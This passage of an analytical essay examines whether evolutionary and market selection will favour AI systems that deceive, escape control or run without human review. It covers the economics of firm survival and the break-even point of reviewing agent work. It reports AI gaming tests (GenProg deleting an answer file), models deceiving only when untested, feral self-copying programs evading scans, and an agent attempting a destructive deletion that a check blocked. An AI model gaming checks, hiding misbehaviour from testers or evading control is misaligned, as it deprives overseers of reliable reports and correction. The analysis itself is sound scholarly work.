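Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring even for AI that people breed. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at opening gates, but AI developers breed for intelligence, and people control cows mainly because people are more intelligent. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says in its summary *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control, whereas breeding for intelligence will make AI more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

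Boudry replies with the example of chess computers, which programmers have bred for better play for decades. They now beat every grandmaster and are no harder to switch off, which supports his point that skill does not bring a desire for power. But a chess program cannot act beyond the board, so this is weak evidence about agents that can send email and spend money. Border collies might be a better example, because shepherds bred them for intelligence and they remained obedient, though they never came close to being as intelligent as the shepherds.

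Breeding for intelligence increases the ability to get around a lock. It may also increase the inclination to do so, depending on what else people select for and whether getting around the lock helps with the task. The argument from milk therefore shows that mistakes in breeding AI could do more harm than mistakes in breeding cattle, but not that such mistakes will become more common.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) give a reason to expect mistakes. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them *phenotypically*, by what they do rather than how they work inside. Such tests easily miss rare disasters. By a common rule of thumb, it would take about three million trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that failures happen less than once in a million uses, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

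In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry repeats his earlier point that breeders have nearly always worked this way. But breeders' mistakes usually spread slowly, while an AI company can send a new model to millions of users in a day.

Simple programs have already exploited weak tests, even when people controlled every copy and set every goal. *The artificial life lesson* describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty software. In one case, the test for a sorting program checked only that no items in the output were out of order, so GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. In another, the test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg's solution deleted the file.

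Boudry and Friederich argue that deception could evolve in a Darwinian way only if each generation became slightly more deceptive without developers ever noticing and selecting against it. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 80 behave well, 15 misbehave openly and 5 misbehave only when nobody is testing them. Rejecting the 15 cuts the share of bad models from 20% to about 6%, although the remaining bad models are all hard to detect. Passing the test gives these models no advantage over the well-behaved ones, as with Christiano's influence-seeking policies.

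The hidden models would spread only if honesty put a model at a disadvantage, for example if a model that cheated on a benchmark outscored one that didn't. So the gradual build-up could happen, despite Boudry and Friederich's doubts, but only if deception is rewarded as well as undetected.

Boudry goes further and denies that current language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings survives more often because the eyes fool birds, but he writes that a chatbot's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, a model that seems to deceive is continuing a story in the way its training text suggests. The claim about spread is too strong, since training rewards flattery and false reports of success whenever they earn better ratings, as in Hendrycks's case of apparent usefulness. Boudry argues more convincingly that deception backfires once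 somebody catches it, because AI companies then retrain the model.

### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the selection of AI systems looks more like ecology than farming, because no single party controls it. They object to Boudry and Friederich's picture of domestication, which may suggest one farmer in charge of the herd. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, alter it and pass it on. Even if the original company selected for docility, a social media platform may select versions that keep people scrolling, and a criminal may select versions that get past security filters.

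Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. The dog breeds and crop varieties of medieval Europe came from the separate and often unconscious decisions of thousands of people. He also finds the variety of people's goals reassuring, because people who want different things will breed AI for different traits, as they did with dogs, so no single type, such as a power-seeking one, is likely to take over.

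That holds only if the breeders want different things. Dairy farmers are also numerous and independent, yet most cows on American dairy farms are Holsteins, because the farmers all sell milk and Holsteins give a lot of it. Selection for milk also made the cows less fertile, which no farmer wanted. Businesses that buy AI agents have different tasks for them, but nearly all want the work done faster and more cheaply. If loosening a constraint reliably saves money, thousands of independent buyers could loosen it without consulting one another.

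Boudry concedes that some breeders will have bad aims, and compares them with tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He insists that the harm then comes from human greed and not from blind evolution. He is right about the cause, and this suggests a remedy, because courts can fine the companies responsible. But it should not much reassure anyone worried about premise 5, because cigarettes killed a very large number of customers even though they had no goals and people controlled every stage of making them.

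Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry dismisses this way of talking, as he and Friederich did in the cocker spaniel case. He is right that the plant's success can be explained without giving it motives, but a buyer can still be worse off because of what he selected.

### If AI goes feral

Both sides agree that AI systems copying themselves without human control would be dangerous, but they disagree about how soon this might happen and how bad it would be. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect control selects for systems that can escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

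The effect can be fast. Suppose a million copies of a self-copying program are loose on the internet, and 1,000 of them carry a change that hides them well. Each month defenders run a scan that deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the hidden ones, and the survivors multiply back to a million. Hidden copies rise from 0.1% of the total to 8% after one scan and 89% after two. A weaker scan that deleted half of the ordinary copies would need twelve rounds to put the hidden ones in the majority. Better control therefore selects more strongly for copies that escape it, unless it deletes them all.

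Deleting every copy is easier early on, when there are few. If only 50 ordinary copies existed, the first scan would more likely than not delete them all. Resistance also can't evolve unless the copies differ, and a program that copies itself exactly produces no differences. An AI agent that can rewrite its own code might not have to wait for a random error that happens to help, which is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect evolving AI to adapt faster than bacteria do.

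The antibiotic comparison fits feral programs much better than it fits models in a laboratory. Defenders delete every copy of a feral program they can find, so copies that hide have an advantage over all the others. A developer running safety tests keeps the models that behave well, so those models need not lose ground to deceptive ones.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities make an AI ecosystem possible. Boudry himself thinks AI will probably go feral at some point, either by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose.

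He expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe. Makers of computer viruses and makers of antivirus software have fought for decades without either side winning for good. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and people would have obedient AI systems to hunt the feral ones. He also objected to the *PNAS* paper's suggestion of a possible "Wuhan moment", arguing that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had long been evolving in wild animals, while AI has always been in captivity. Müller and colleagues say that he misread the comparison. They meant that people had known the possible routes to a pandemic in advance and could have regulated them more strictly.

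Boudry's reasons for calm depend on what the feral systems are like. A parasite that needs its host does better in evolutionary terms if some hosts survive, and feral AI would at first need computers and power stations that people maintain. That protection would weaken if AI could maintain this equipment itself. Boudry also admits in a footnote that humans are an exception to his rule about predators and prey, because they helped exterminate several large animals. He considers that contest too unequal to be a guide, because feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as people.

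Captivity may also be less of a handicap than Boudry suggests. Developers have already trained AI agents to write software and operate computers, whereas a virus had to evolve all its abilities. But developers have also trained agents to be helpful. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. How long such traits would last in AI agents depends on how much they hinder survival and copying. Among programs that copy themselves in minutes, selection could quickly remove a trait that hinders them a lot, but one that hinders them only slightly might last a long time.

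Boudry and Friederich also raise the possibility that very intelligent AI would plan its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. A single system might do this, or several that cooperate. But rival systems, like Hendrycks's breeders, could foresee a bad result and still be under pressure to copy whatever wins.

Müller and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by invoking the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that the principle tends to ignore the harm of going without a technology. He blames it for deaths from coal smoke in places where fear held back nuclear power. He still supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

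## Whether markets remove less effective firms

Premise 4 holds that competitive pressure outweighs people's intentions, customers' wishes and the law. Among firms, that pressure is *market selection*, in which more profitable firms grow and less profitable ones shrink or close. If market selection is fast and thorough, Ashby's managers can keep approving every action only until the company runs out of money, but if mediocre firms can survive for decades, Ashby can keep its reviewers and accept a smaller profit. Economists have disagreed since 1950 about which better describes real markets.

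### Survival without foresight

The standard theory of the firm assumes that firms maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can do this without knowing the future. If one plan has a higher average profit than another but a greater risk of loss, there is no fact about which one maximizes profit. He suggested that economists could drop the assumption, because the market removes firms that make losses and leaves those that make a profit, whether through reasoning or luck.

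Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict where there will still be traffic after a few hours, even though the drivers didn't know. If the stations were on another road, the traffic would end up there instead, even if every driver made the same choice as before. Arguments about AI and competition have the same form. Someone who knows that unsupervised agents are cheaper can predict that they will spread without knowing why any executive bought them.

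In his version of selection, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, so a market full of slow firms can stay slow. Ashby's approvals don't put it at a disadvantage as long as every rival has them too. Selection can also act only on practices that somebody has tried. How common a practice becomes therefore depends on how likely firms are to try it as well as on how well it does afterward. If no developer offers an agent that is both cheap and tightly constrained, such agents can't spread, however well they would perform.

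Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So before crediting a century-old business's methods for its survival, one has to know how many other businesses started. Likewise, a start-up that hands everything to AI agents and grows tenfold may just have been lucky if a thousand others did the same and failed.

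Managers copy such firms anyway. Alchian compares imitation to heredity and innovation to mutation. Managers imitate because they can't tell which of a successful firm's habits made it successful, and because nobody blames them for following convention. They can't rely on trial and error because conditions change between trials. Suppose Ashby drops approvals in March and has a better year. It will probably also have switched to a newer AI model, so it won't know which change helped.

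In 1953, Milton Friedman went further than Alchian. He argued that businesses whose habits come close to maximizing returns will prosper and others will lose resources, so economists may treat firms *as if* they maximized returns. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he had worked out the geometry. Alchian's version is enough for the weak conclusion about AI, since a practice can spread by being better than the available alternatives. The strong conclusion needs something closer to Friedman's view that selection is thorough enough for an observer to ignore what managers want.

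### What selection needs in order to work

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, objected in 1952 that Alchian's analogy leaves out intention. Animals compete because they produce more offspring than can survive, but firms do not breed, so an economist has to explain why anyone keeps founding new ones. The usual answer is that people want profits, which brings back the motives Alchian had set aside. Penrose added that firms change their environment to suit themselves, for example by persuading customers or lobbying legislators.

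Penrose also had a political objection. In a passage quoted by Levallois in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she warned that the analogy surrounds the growth of firms "with an aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability". Her example was John D. Rockefeller, who described the growth of a large business as the survival of the fittest. The warning also applies to AI, since an executive who lays off human reviewers may prefer to attribute the decision to evolution. But it doesn't refute Alchian, who didn't deny that people have purposes, only that their purposes determine who survives. According to Levallois, Penrose later became friendlier to evolutionary thinking in economics.

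Winter's (1964) *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* examines the conditions under which selection would produce the firms that Friedman described. One condition is that firms keep their practices for longer than they take to grow. Suppose Brook has an excellent year with unsupervised agents and spends the profits on doubling in size. Then a new manager, worried about an error, brings back approvals. Approvals now apply across a firm twice as large, even though working without them earned the money for that growth.

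The other condition is that firms use their profits to grow. A family that owns a firm may spend the profits on houses, and a cautious manager may leave them in the bank. In both cases, the better practice earns more money without gaining market share.

Richard Nelson and Winter built these ideas into *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the 1982 book that founded modern evolutionary economics. In their theory, firms follow decision rules, or *routines*, and search for new ones instead of calculating the best possible action, and the more profitable firms tend to drive out the rest. Nelson and Winter acknowledged that which rule is most profitable can depend on market conditions, including how many other firms follow it. This difficulty matters for AI because letting agents work overnight, for example, may be very profitable while most rivals still wait for approvals, but much less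 so once every firm does it and prices have fallen.

Competition also acts on all of a firm's practices together. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out that profits and losses fall on the whole firm, and reach the people inside it only through its accounts and incentives. The same is true of AI agents. If Brook's accounts credit an agent with the hours it saves but charge the cost of fixing its mistakes to customer service, Brook will keep an agent that loses it money. And if Brook grows because of a gifted sales team, its careless use of agents will grow too. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and it can spread a harmful practice.

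### When the most profitable firm doesn't win

Later economists tested Friedman's claim with mathematics and found several conditions under which it fails.

When a market has few competitors, the firms that survive may not be the ones that maximize profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power can improve its chances relative to its rivals by giving up some profit, if doing so hurts them more. Suppose two bakeries share a town, baking costs nothing, and the price of bread falls as they bake more. If each bakes 400 loaves a day, bread sells for $4 and each bakery takes in $1,600. If one bakes 600 instead, the price drops to $2, so that bakery takes in $1,200 and the other takes in $800. If the poorer bakery is the first to close, the "spiteful" one survives, even though it could have earned more by baking 400.

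With a hundred bakeries, one baker's extra loaves would hardly move the price, so spite would achieve nothing. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so Schaffer's result could apply to them. A developer might give a model away, or release one early, to deprive a rival of paying customers. Spite can benefit the public, who get cheaper bread in the example. But in a market with so few firms, one can't infer that whatever spreads is profitable.

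Another condition is that the firm can run out of money. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, considered firms with uncertain earnings whose owners want the largest possible stream of dividends. Each extra dollar left in the firm earns less than the one before, so the owners withdraw any capital above a certain level. A long enough run of bad luck will exhaust any fixed reserve, and such a run will eventually come, so a firm that maximizes its owners' profit is certain to fail. A firm that pays out less than its owners would like can keep building up reserves and may last forever. If new firms behave in varied enough ways, practically all the survivors after a long time will be firms that did not maximize profit.

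But "eventually" may be a long time. Suppose a firm earns $1 million in an average year, with a standard deviation of $2 million, so that it makes a loss in about three years out of ten. If it starts with a reserve of $5 million and its owners withdraw everything above that amount, it will last about 17 years on average. With $10 million instead of $5 million, it will last about 285 years. If it starts with $5 million and steadily pays out half its average earnings, it has a 71% chance of never failing. The theorem therefore matters for firms with small reserves and erratic earnings, but hardly at all for a company with plenty of cash.

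Dutta and Radner's result resembles Hendrycks's prediction that selection favors power-seeking. In their model, the firms that last keep more resources than their owners want. But hoarding helps in the model only because a firm that runs out of money has to close and can't easily raise more. Hoarding need not help an AI agent that has no budget of its own.

A firm can also get its capital from profits or from investors, and selection works differently in the two cases. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, first modeled an economy in which firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Under fairly mild assumptions, only profit maximizers survive, as Friedman expected. But as the successful firms expand, prices change, which changes who is successful, and the economy may cycle endlessly, with firms producing too much or too little. The economist Tjalling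 Koopmans argued in the 1950s that anyone who believes in profit maximization because of selection should model the selection and not just assume its outcome. The same advice applies to predictions about which AI systems will win.

When Blume and Easley added investors to their model, selection acted on the investors' beliefs. An unprofitable firm can stay open as long as someone who mistakenly believes in it has money left. Whether the market eventually removes such firms depends on whether investors with mistaken beliefs run out of money.

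Investors with inaccurate beliefs do go broke if markets are *complete*, which means people can trade claims on every possible future event. Suppose two investors each own half the money in a market and bet all of it, round after round, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each divides her money between heads and tails in proportion to the odds she believes. One knows the true odds, and the other thinks the coin is fair. After about 230 tosses, the second investor will typically have only 1% of the money. Smaller errors lead to slower losses. If she had put the chance of heads at 55%, losing that much would have taken about 900 tosses.

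Real markets are incomplete, and in incomplete markets the people with accurate beliefs may be the ones who disappear. Blume and Easley (2007) describe how this can happen in *Market Competition and Selection*. Some investors are far too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Investors with accurate beliefs see that it is a poor buy at that price, so they save less and spend more now. This is sensible for each of them, but their share of the wealth shrinks because the optimists keep saving.

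Markets are probably least complete for AI risk. An investor who thinks that unsupervised agents will cause a rare disaster can't easily bet on it. The disaster may not come for decades, and if it is bad enough, the people who owe her money won't be able to pay. Until then, investors who ignore the danger will earn higher returns than she does. Their mistaken belief could become more common in the market, and so could the firms they fund.

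These results undermine the usual argument from premise 3 to premise 4, which is that a practice will take over because it saves money. They refute Friedman's claim that surviving firms behave as if they maximized profit. They don't show that the AI argument is false, because a practice can spread without being the most profitable one.

### How much inefficiency firms survive

Firms that make the same product differ greatly in efficiency, though they would be about equally efficient if market selection were thorough. In a 2011 survey, the economist Chad Syverson reported that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Other economists have found ratios above five to one in China and India. Some of the gap is probably measurement error, and some of it reflects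 better workers or machines that the statistics miss, but the gap is too large and too common to dismiss.

Human approval of an agent's work would have to be very expensive to put a firm at that much of a disadvantage. Even if dropping step-by-step approval explained the whole 25% difference in code shipped among Anthropic's business customers, and shipping code were all a firm did, the gap would be much smaller than the one between two factories that both stay in business.

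The gaps also last for some time. Studies in Syverson's survey typically find that 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or lag remains a year later, so competitors don't catch up at once. But even at 80% a year, only a third of a lead is left after five years, and selection takes much longer than that. In the simple model, a growth advantage of three percentage points had to last a century to bring unsupervised firms from 5% of the market to half.

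Selection is stronger where customers can switch easily. Syverson showed this in 2004 with ready-mixed concrete, which hardens in the truck and can't travel far, so each area is its own market. The least efficient plants survived where plants were scattered, but were missing where many plants stood close together and builders could choose among them. In those crowded areas, average productivity was higher and the plants were more alike. A retailer can hire Brook or Ashby from anywhere in the world, so the market for AI-built shops is probably closer to the crowded areas.

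Selection is also strong in retail. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all productivity growth in American retailing during the 1990s came from more productive stores opening and less productive ones closing. Existing stores hardly improved. The average for manufacturing therefore isn't a safe guide to every industry.

### Profit, productivity and growth

Efficiency is only one source of profit. In most data, economists see a plant's revenue but not its prices, so a plant that charges more looks more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem in 2008 by studying 11 products that are nearly the same whoever makes them, including white bread, block ice, concrete and cardboard boxes. They used five rounds of the American census of manufactures, from 1977 to 1997, which recorded both quantities and revenues for these products. The more efficient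 plants tended to charge less. Both efficiency and strong demand helped a plant survive, but differences in demand mattered more. They concluded that markets select for profitability, not productivity alone.

This finding implies that Ashby can survive with higher costs if retailers value its approvals enough to pay, say, 20% more for code that a person has checked. The market also may not pick the technically better system. A well-advertised agent, or one that comes with software a firm already has, may beat a safer and cheaper one.

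Profit also has to lead to growth, and the link seems loose. Economists often start from Gibrat's law, under which a firm's percentage growth is random and doesn't depend on its size. They then look for departures from it, as *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* describes. In 2015, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues used data on manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain to test how well productivity explains which firms grow. A firm's productivity relative to its competitors explained very little of the variation in growth. Changes in its productivity explained more, but together the two accounted for no more than about a fifth. Most of the rest came from lasting features of individual firms that the data did not identify.

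The link has also weakened in the United States. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues reported in 2020 that American firms respond less to changes in their own productivity than they did in the 1980s. Firms whose productivity rises add fewer workers than similar firms used to, and firms whose productivity falls cut fewer. Productivity differences between firms grew over the same period, so selection weakened even though it had more variation to act on. The data end before AI agents existed, and agents could change this pattern.

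Badly managed firms are much like firms that are slow to adopt AI, since in both cases better practices are available and other firms already use them. In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the same four countries. Interviewers scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as tracking output and dealing with poor performers, without telling managers they were being scored. Firms with higher scores tended to be more productive and more likely to survive, so the market was selecting against bad management. But many firms with very low scores were still in business, especially where competition was weak or where the founder's eldest son had inherited the company.

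A survey that scores management can't rule out that successful firms are better managed because they can afford to be. Bloom and colleagues therefore ran an experiment among Indian textile firms, published in 2013. They gave a random group of plants free consulting on routine practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity at these plants rose by 17% in the first year. The owners had not adopted the practices before, often because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would be profitable. Competition had not forced them to, because tariffs kept out foreign cloth and the better firms did not expand. Owners were reluctant to trust managers from outside the family, and a firm's size depended heavily on how many male relatives could run it.

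When the researchers returned eight or nine years later, the plants had dropped about half of the new practices, often after a manager left. The practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but hardly at all to competitors. These firms met Alchian's and Winter's conditions poorly, because they did not reliably keep practices that worked or copy them from competitors.

*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) reviews several theoretical reasons why weak firms last. In simulations by Carroll and Harrison, competition took a very long time to reach its final state, and a weaker strategy could survive permanently if it became established early. Barnett's model assumes that large organizations have protections that small ones lack, so they can survive without being strong competitors. As the model predicts, he found that large survivors put less competitive pressure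 on other firms. In a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, firms' results depend on skill and on luck that persists from year to year. If extreme luck is common enough, the firms with outstanding results are mostly the lucky ones, and selection can even work against the most skilled.

If cautious use of agents becomes the norm in hospitals before anyone offers a cheaper alternative, it may persist even after it stops making economic sense. An early start could also protect careless use by making it hard for safer competitors to enter the market.

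### What the AI argument has to assume

For market selection to spread unsafe AI against people's wishes, four things have to be true of the market, in addition to any advantage that the AI itself brings:

- *Many rivals.* Otherwise a firm with market power can afford to be careful, or can win by hurting a competitor.
- *Easy entry.* If every existing firm is cautious, somebody has to be able to start one that isn't.
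- *Growth that follows profit.* A firm that earns more has to expand, or others have to copy it.
- *Traits that stay put.* Firms have to keep their way of using AI for long enough to be selected for it.

AI agents could make it much easier to enter a market. A founder who once needed twenty programmers may need only two and a subscription to AI agents, so new firms would soon fill niches that cautious firms have neglected. Agents could also make growth depend more closely on profit. A textile mill or consultancy that gets more orders has to find managers it trusts, and the difficulty of doing so held back the Indian firms. Brook only has to rent more computing power and run more copies of its agent. If it earns a higher margin than Ashby, it could double its business in weeks, whereas a manufacturer would need years.

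Copying also makes some traits more durable. A routine that employees know only from memory can disappear when they resign, as happened in the mills, whereas an agent's instructions are in a file that can be copied exactly. But firms may rewrite that file whenever a new model comes out. If they change their policy on approvals every year or two, selection has too little time to work, because even in the simple model's fastest case, unsupervised firms take 12 years to reach half the market without imitation. Quick copying also lets Ashby adopt Brook's methods before losing many customers to Brook. The practice would then spread through imitation rather than selection, and managers can choose not to imitate.

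Thousands of firms use AI agents, but only a handful develop the models on which the best agents run. Unsafe practices can therefore spread through a shared supplier, a route that economists who study textile mills and bakeries have had little reason to consider. When Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, many of its customers began letting agents work without step-by-step approval, and none of them had to outgrow a competitor first. A supplier can change an entire industry's habits in a day and change them back just as fast, and regulators would have only a few companies to persuade. This concentration gives people someone to hold responsible, but the competitive pressure remains because those companies compete hard with one another.

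Investors also loosen the link between profit and growth. Uber, founded in 2009, had its first annual operating profit in 2023, and in the meantime it took a great deal of business from taxi firms that had to cover their costs. An AI company with patient investors could also sell its agents below cost for years. Its growth would then be evidence of what investors expect, not evidence that its agents do the work more cheaply. If investors overestimate how well agents manage without supervision, they will pay for more autonomy than the agents' performance justifies. Investors could also fund caution, as founders with a controlling stake sometimes do, but they would have to keep funding it for as long as it cost more than it earned.

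Market selection is therefore most likely to produce outcomes people don't want where customers can switch easily, new firms can start cheaply and successful ones can expand without hiring. Online services fit this description better than hospitals, power companies or most factories. Even in those slower industries, selection acts on the weakest firms. A financially healthy hospital group can pay people to check what its agents do, and the evidence on productivity suggests that it could keep doing so for many years. A competitor that barely breaks even may have to either cut its reviewers or go out of business, even if its managers value the reviewers just as much.

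## Whether handing more decisions to AI makes a firm more competitive

The claim that AI gives firms an edge can mean that firms profit from using AI, from using AI agents, or from removing human review. Only the last supports the selection argument. Ashby and Brook use the same agents, so the agents alone give neither firm an advantage over the other. Brook outgrows Ashby only if working without approvals earns more than the extra mistakes cost. Much of the evidence people offer for premise 3 concerns the first two claims.

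### What AI and agents are worth

For most firms, the measured gains from AI are still small. In early 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment over three years. Using data on more than 12,000 European firms, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that adopting AI raised labor productivity by about 4%. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found in 2025 that American manufacturers tended to become less productive when they first adopted AI and gained only later, so selection based on first-year productivity would have favored firms that didn't adopt it.

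These studies cover tools ranging from forecasting software to chatbots, and most of the data predate agents that can work alone for hours. Agents seem to bring larger gains, at least in software. A 2025 study by the economist Suproteem Sarkar found that after the code editor Cursor made an agent its default way of writing code, companies that used Cursor merged about 39% more code changes than companies that did not. But a colleague usually reviews code changes before they are merged, so this is evidence for using agents, but not for dropping review.

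AI companies use agents most heavily. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The article also reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models are improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the acceleration, though METR had no control group.

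On an average day in October, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. Most researchers had at least four running at once at the day's peak. Nobody can read every command from four agents and also do their own work. Researchers who use agents at this scale already have to give up approving each step, although they can still check the results.

### The business case for control

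The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect competition to keep people in charge. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They accept that firms will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish. But AI's work on such tasks is harder to follow and correct, and they think the resulting risks will deter firms from giving up too much control. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of directing and overseeing AI systems.

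Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had the strongest safety culture of four leading companies, and it also had the best safety record and the most commercial success. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulators, and the outcome is still open. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of Waymo's success, though four companies are a small sample and regulators had the power to revoke licenses.

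The example is better evidence for tight constraints than for human review. Waymo's cars carried passengers with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's software generally required a driver ready to take over. Uber's test car had a safety driver when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but she was looking at her phone. Waymo, the most successful company in the example, gave its system a great deal of autonomy and constrained it carefully.

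Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree. They distinguish control in general from having a person approve every action, which they expect to become rubber-stamping or lose out to a less safe alternative. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs, limited access to data and systems, and actions that people can reverse. They largely agree with Hendrycks that competition works against step-by-step approval, but disagree with him about whether firms will also give up other forms of control.

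If firms pay for control because AI agents make mistakes, this protection shrinks as AI improves and makes fewer errors. How much it shrinks depends on the cost of review and the errors it prevents.

### The error rate at which review stops paying

Suppose a review takes an Ashby employee six minutes and costs $5. A serious error costs Ashby $2,000, and reviewers catch 80% of such errors. If one change in 100 contains a serious error, a review saves $16 on average (0.01 × 0.8 × $2,000), well above the $5 it costs. If only one change in 1,000 does, a review saves $1.60 on average, and Ashby would make more money without reviews.

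In general, review pays as long as

p > c / (d × L)

where *p* is the share of changes that contain a serious error, *c* is the cost of a review, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *L* is what an error costs the firm. The table keeps the cost of a review at $5 and varies the rest.

| Situation | Errors caught | Cost of an error to the firm | Review pays if errors exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
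| Careful reviewer | 80% | $2,000 | 0.31% (1 in 320) |
| Reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | $2,000 | 1.8% (1 in 54) |
| Careful reviewer, with outsiders bearing 90% of the harm | 80% | $200 | 3.1% (1 in 32) |
| Careful reviewer of a payment page | 80% | $50,000 | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |
| Inattentive reviewer behind an automated check | 0.57% | $2,000 | 44% |

The last row draws on Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, in which the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers stopped only 6 of those. A reviewer as careless as the testers would therefore add almost nothing to the check, but one who caught half of what it missed would be worth paying if about one command in 22 were dangerous.

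By the same calculation, if outsiders bear 90% of the harm, Ashby will want to stop reviewing once the error rate falls below 3.1%, but review remains worthwhile for society as a whole until the rate falls below 0.31%. Between those two rates, a firm can make money by dropping a safeguard that is worth more to society than it costs.

Better AI can also increase the amount of other work a firm gives up when employees spend time on review. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to speed up a program that adapts an AI model to a new use. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If Ashby's employees could likewise get 1.8 times as much done in their other work, each hour of review would displace 1.8 times as much of that work. A careful reviewer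 would then be worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 0.56%, instead of 0.31%.

On the other hand, firms give better agents bigger jobs, where a mistake can do more damage. If errors become ten times rarer but ten times as damaging, review prevents as much expected damage as before. In one session at Anthropic, for example, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand computing units and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of chips. An automated check blocked what could have been a very expensive mistake.

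### How often agents fail now

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent can complete a paid job by itself. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, including Hendrycks, introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes it in *AI打工大排行* (2026) as a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

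In October 2025, the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Part of the gain may come from the surrounding software and larger budgets. In the July test, for example, a second AI agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

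The success rate rose 16-fold in just over a year, which weakens the case that errors will keep people in control for long. But whether a firm needs to review AI work depends on the failure rate, which has fallen only from 97.5% to 59%. A firm that delivered everything unchecked would still send most of its clients unacceptable work. It also could not yet leave the checking to AI. When the index's developers tried AI judges, the judges overestimated the success rate of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold.

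If 41.3% of an agent's attempts succeed, a firm has to review its work to make a profit. The projects were worth about $600 each on average. Suppose an attempt costs $150 and an hour of checking costs $50. Each acceptable project then costs about $484 ($200 divided by 0.413), including the failed attempts. The firm could sell those projects at a profit and give the rest to freelancers, but only if somebody can tell which projects are acceptable.

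This could change soon. If the odds of success rose by the same factor over the next 13 months as over the last 13, about 5% of projects would fail. That extrapolation is crude, since the last few percent of projects may be much harder than the rest. At a 5% failure rate, an hour's check that caught 80% of bad work would pay only if a rejected project cost the firm more than about $1,250, counting future orders from the same client. A firm with loyal clients might keep checking, while one that uses the same agent to sell cheap work to strangers might stop.

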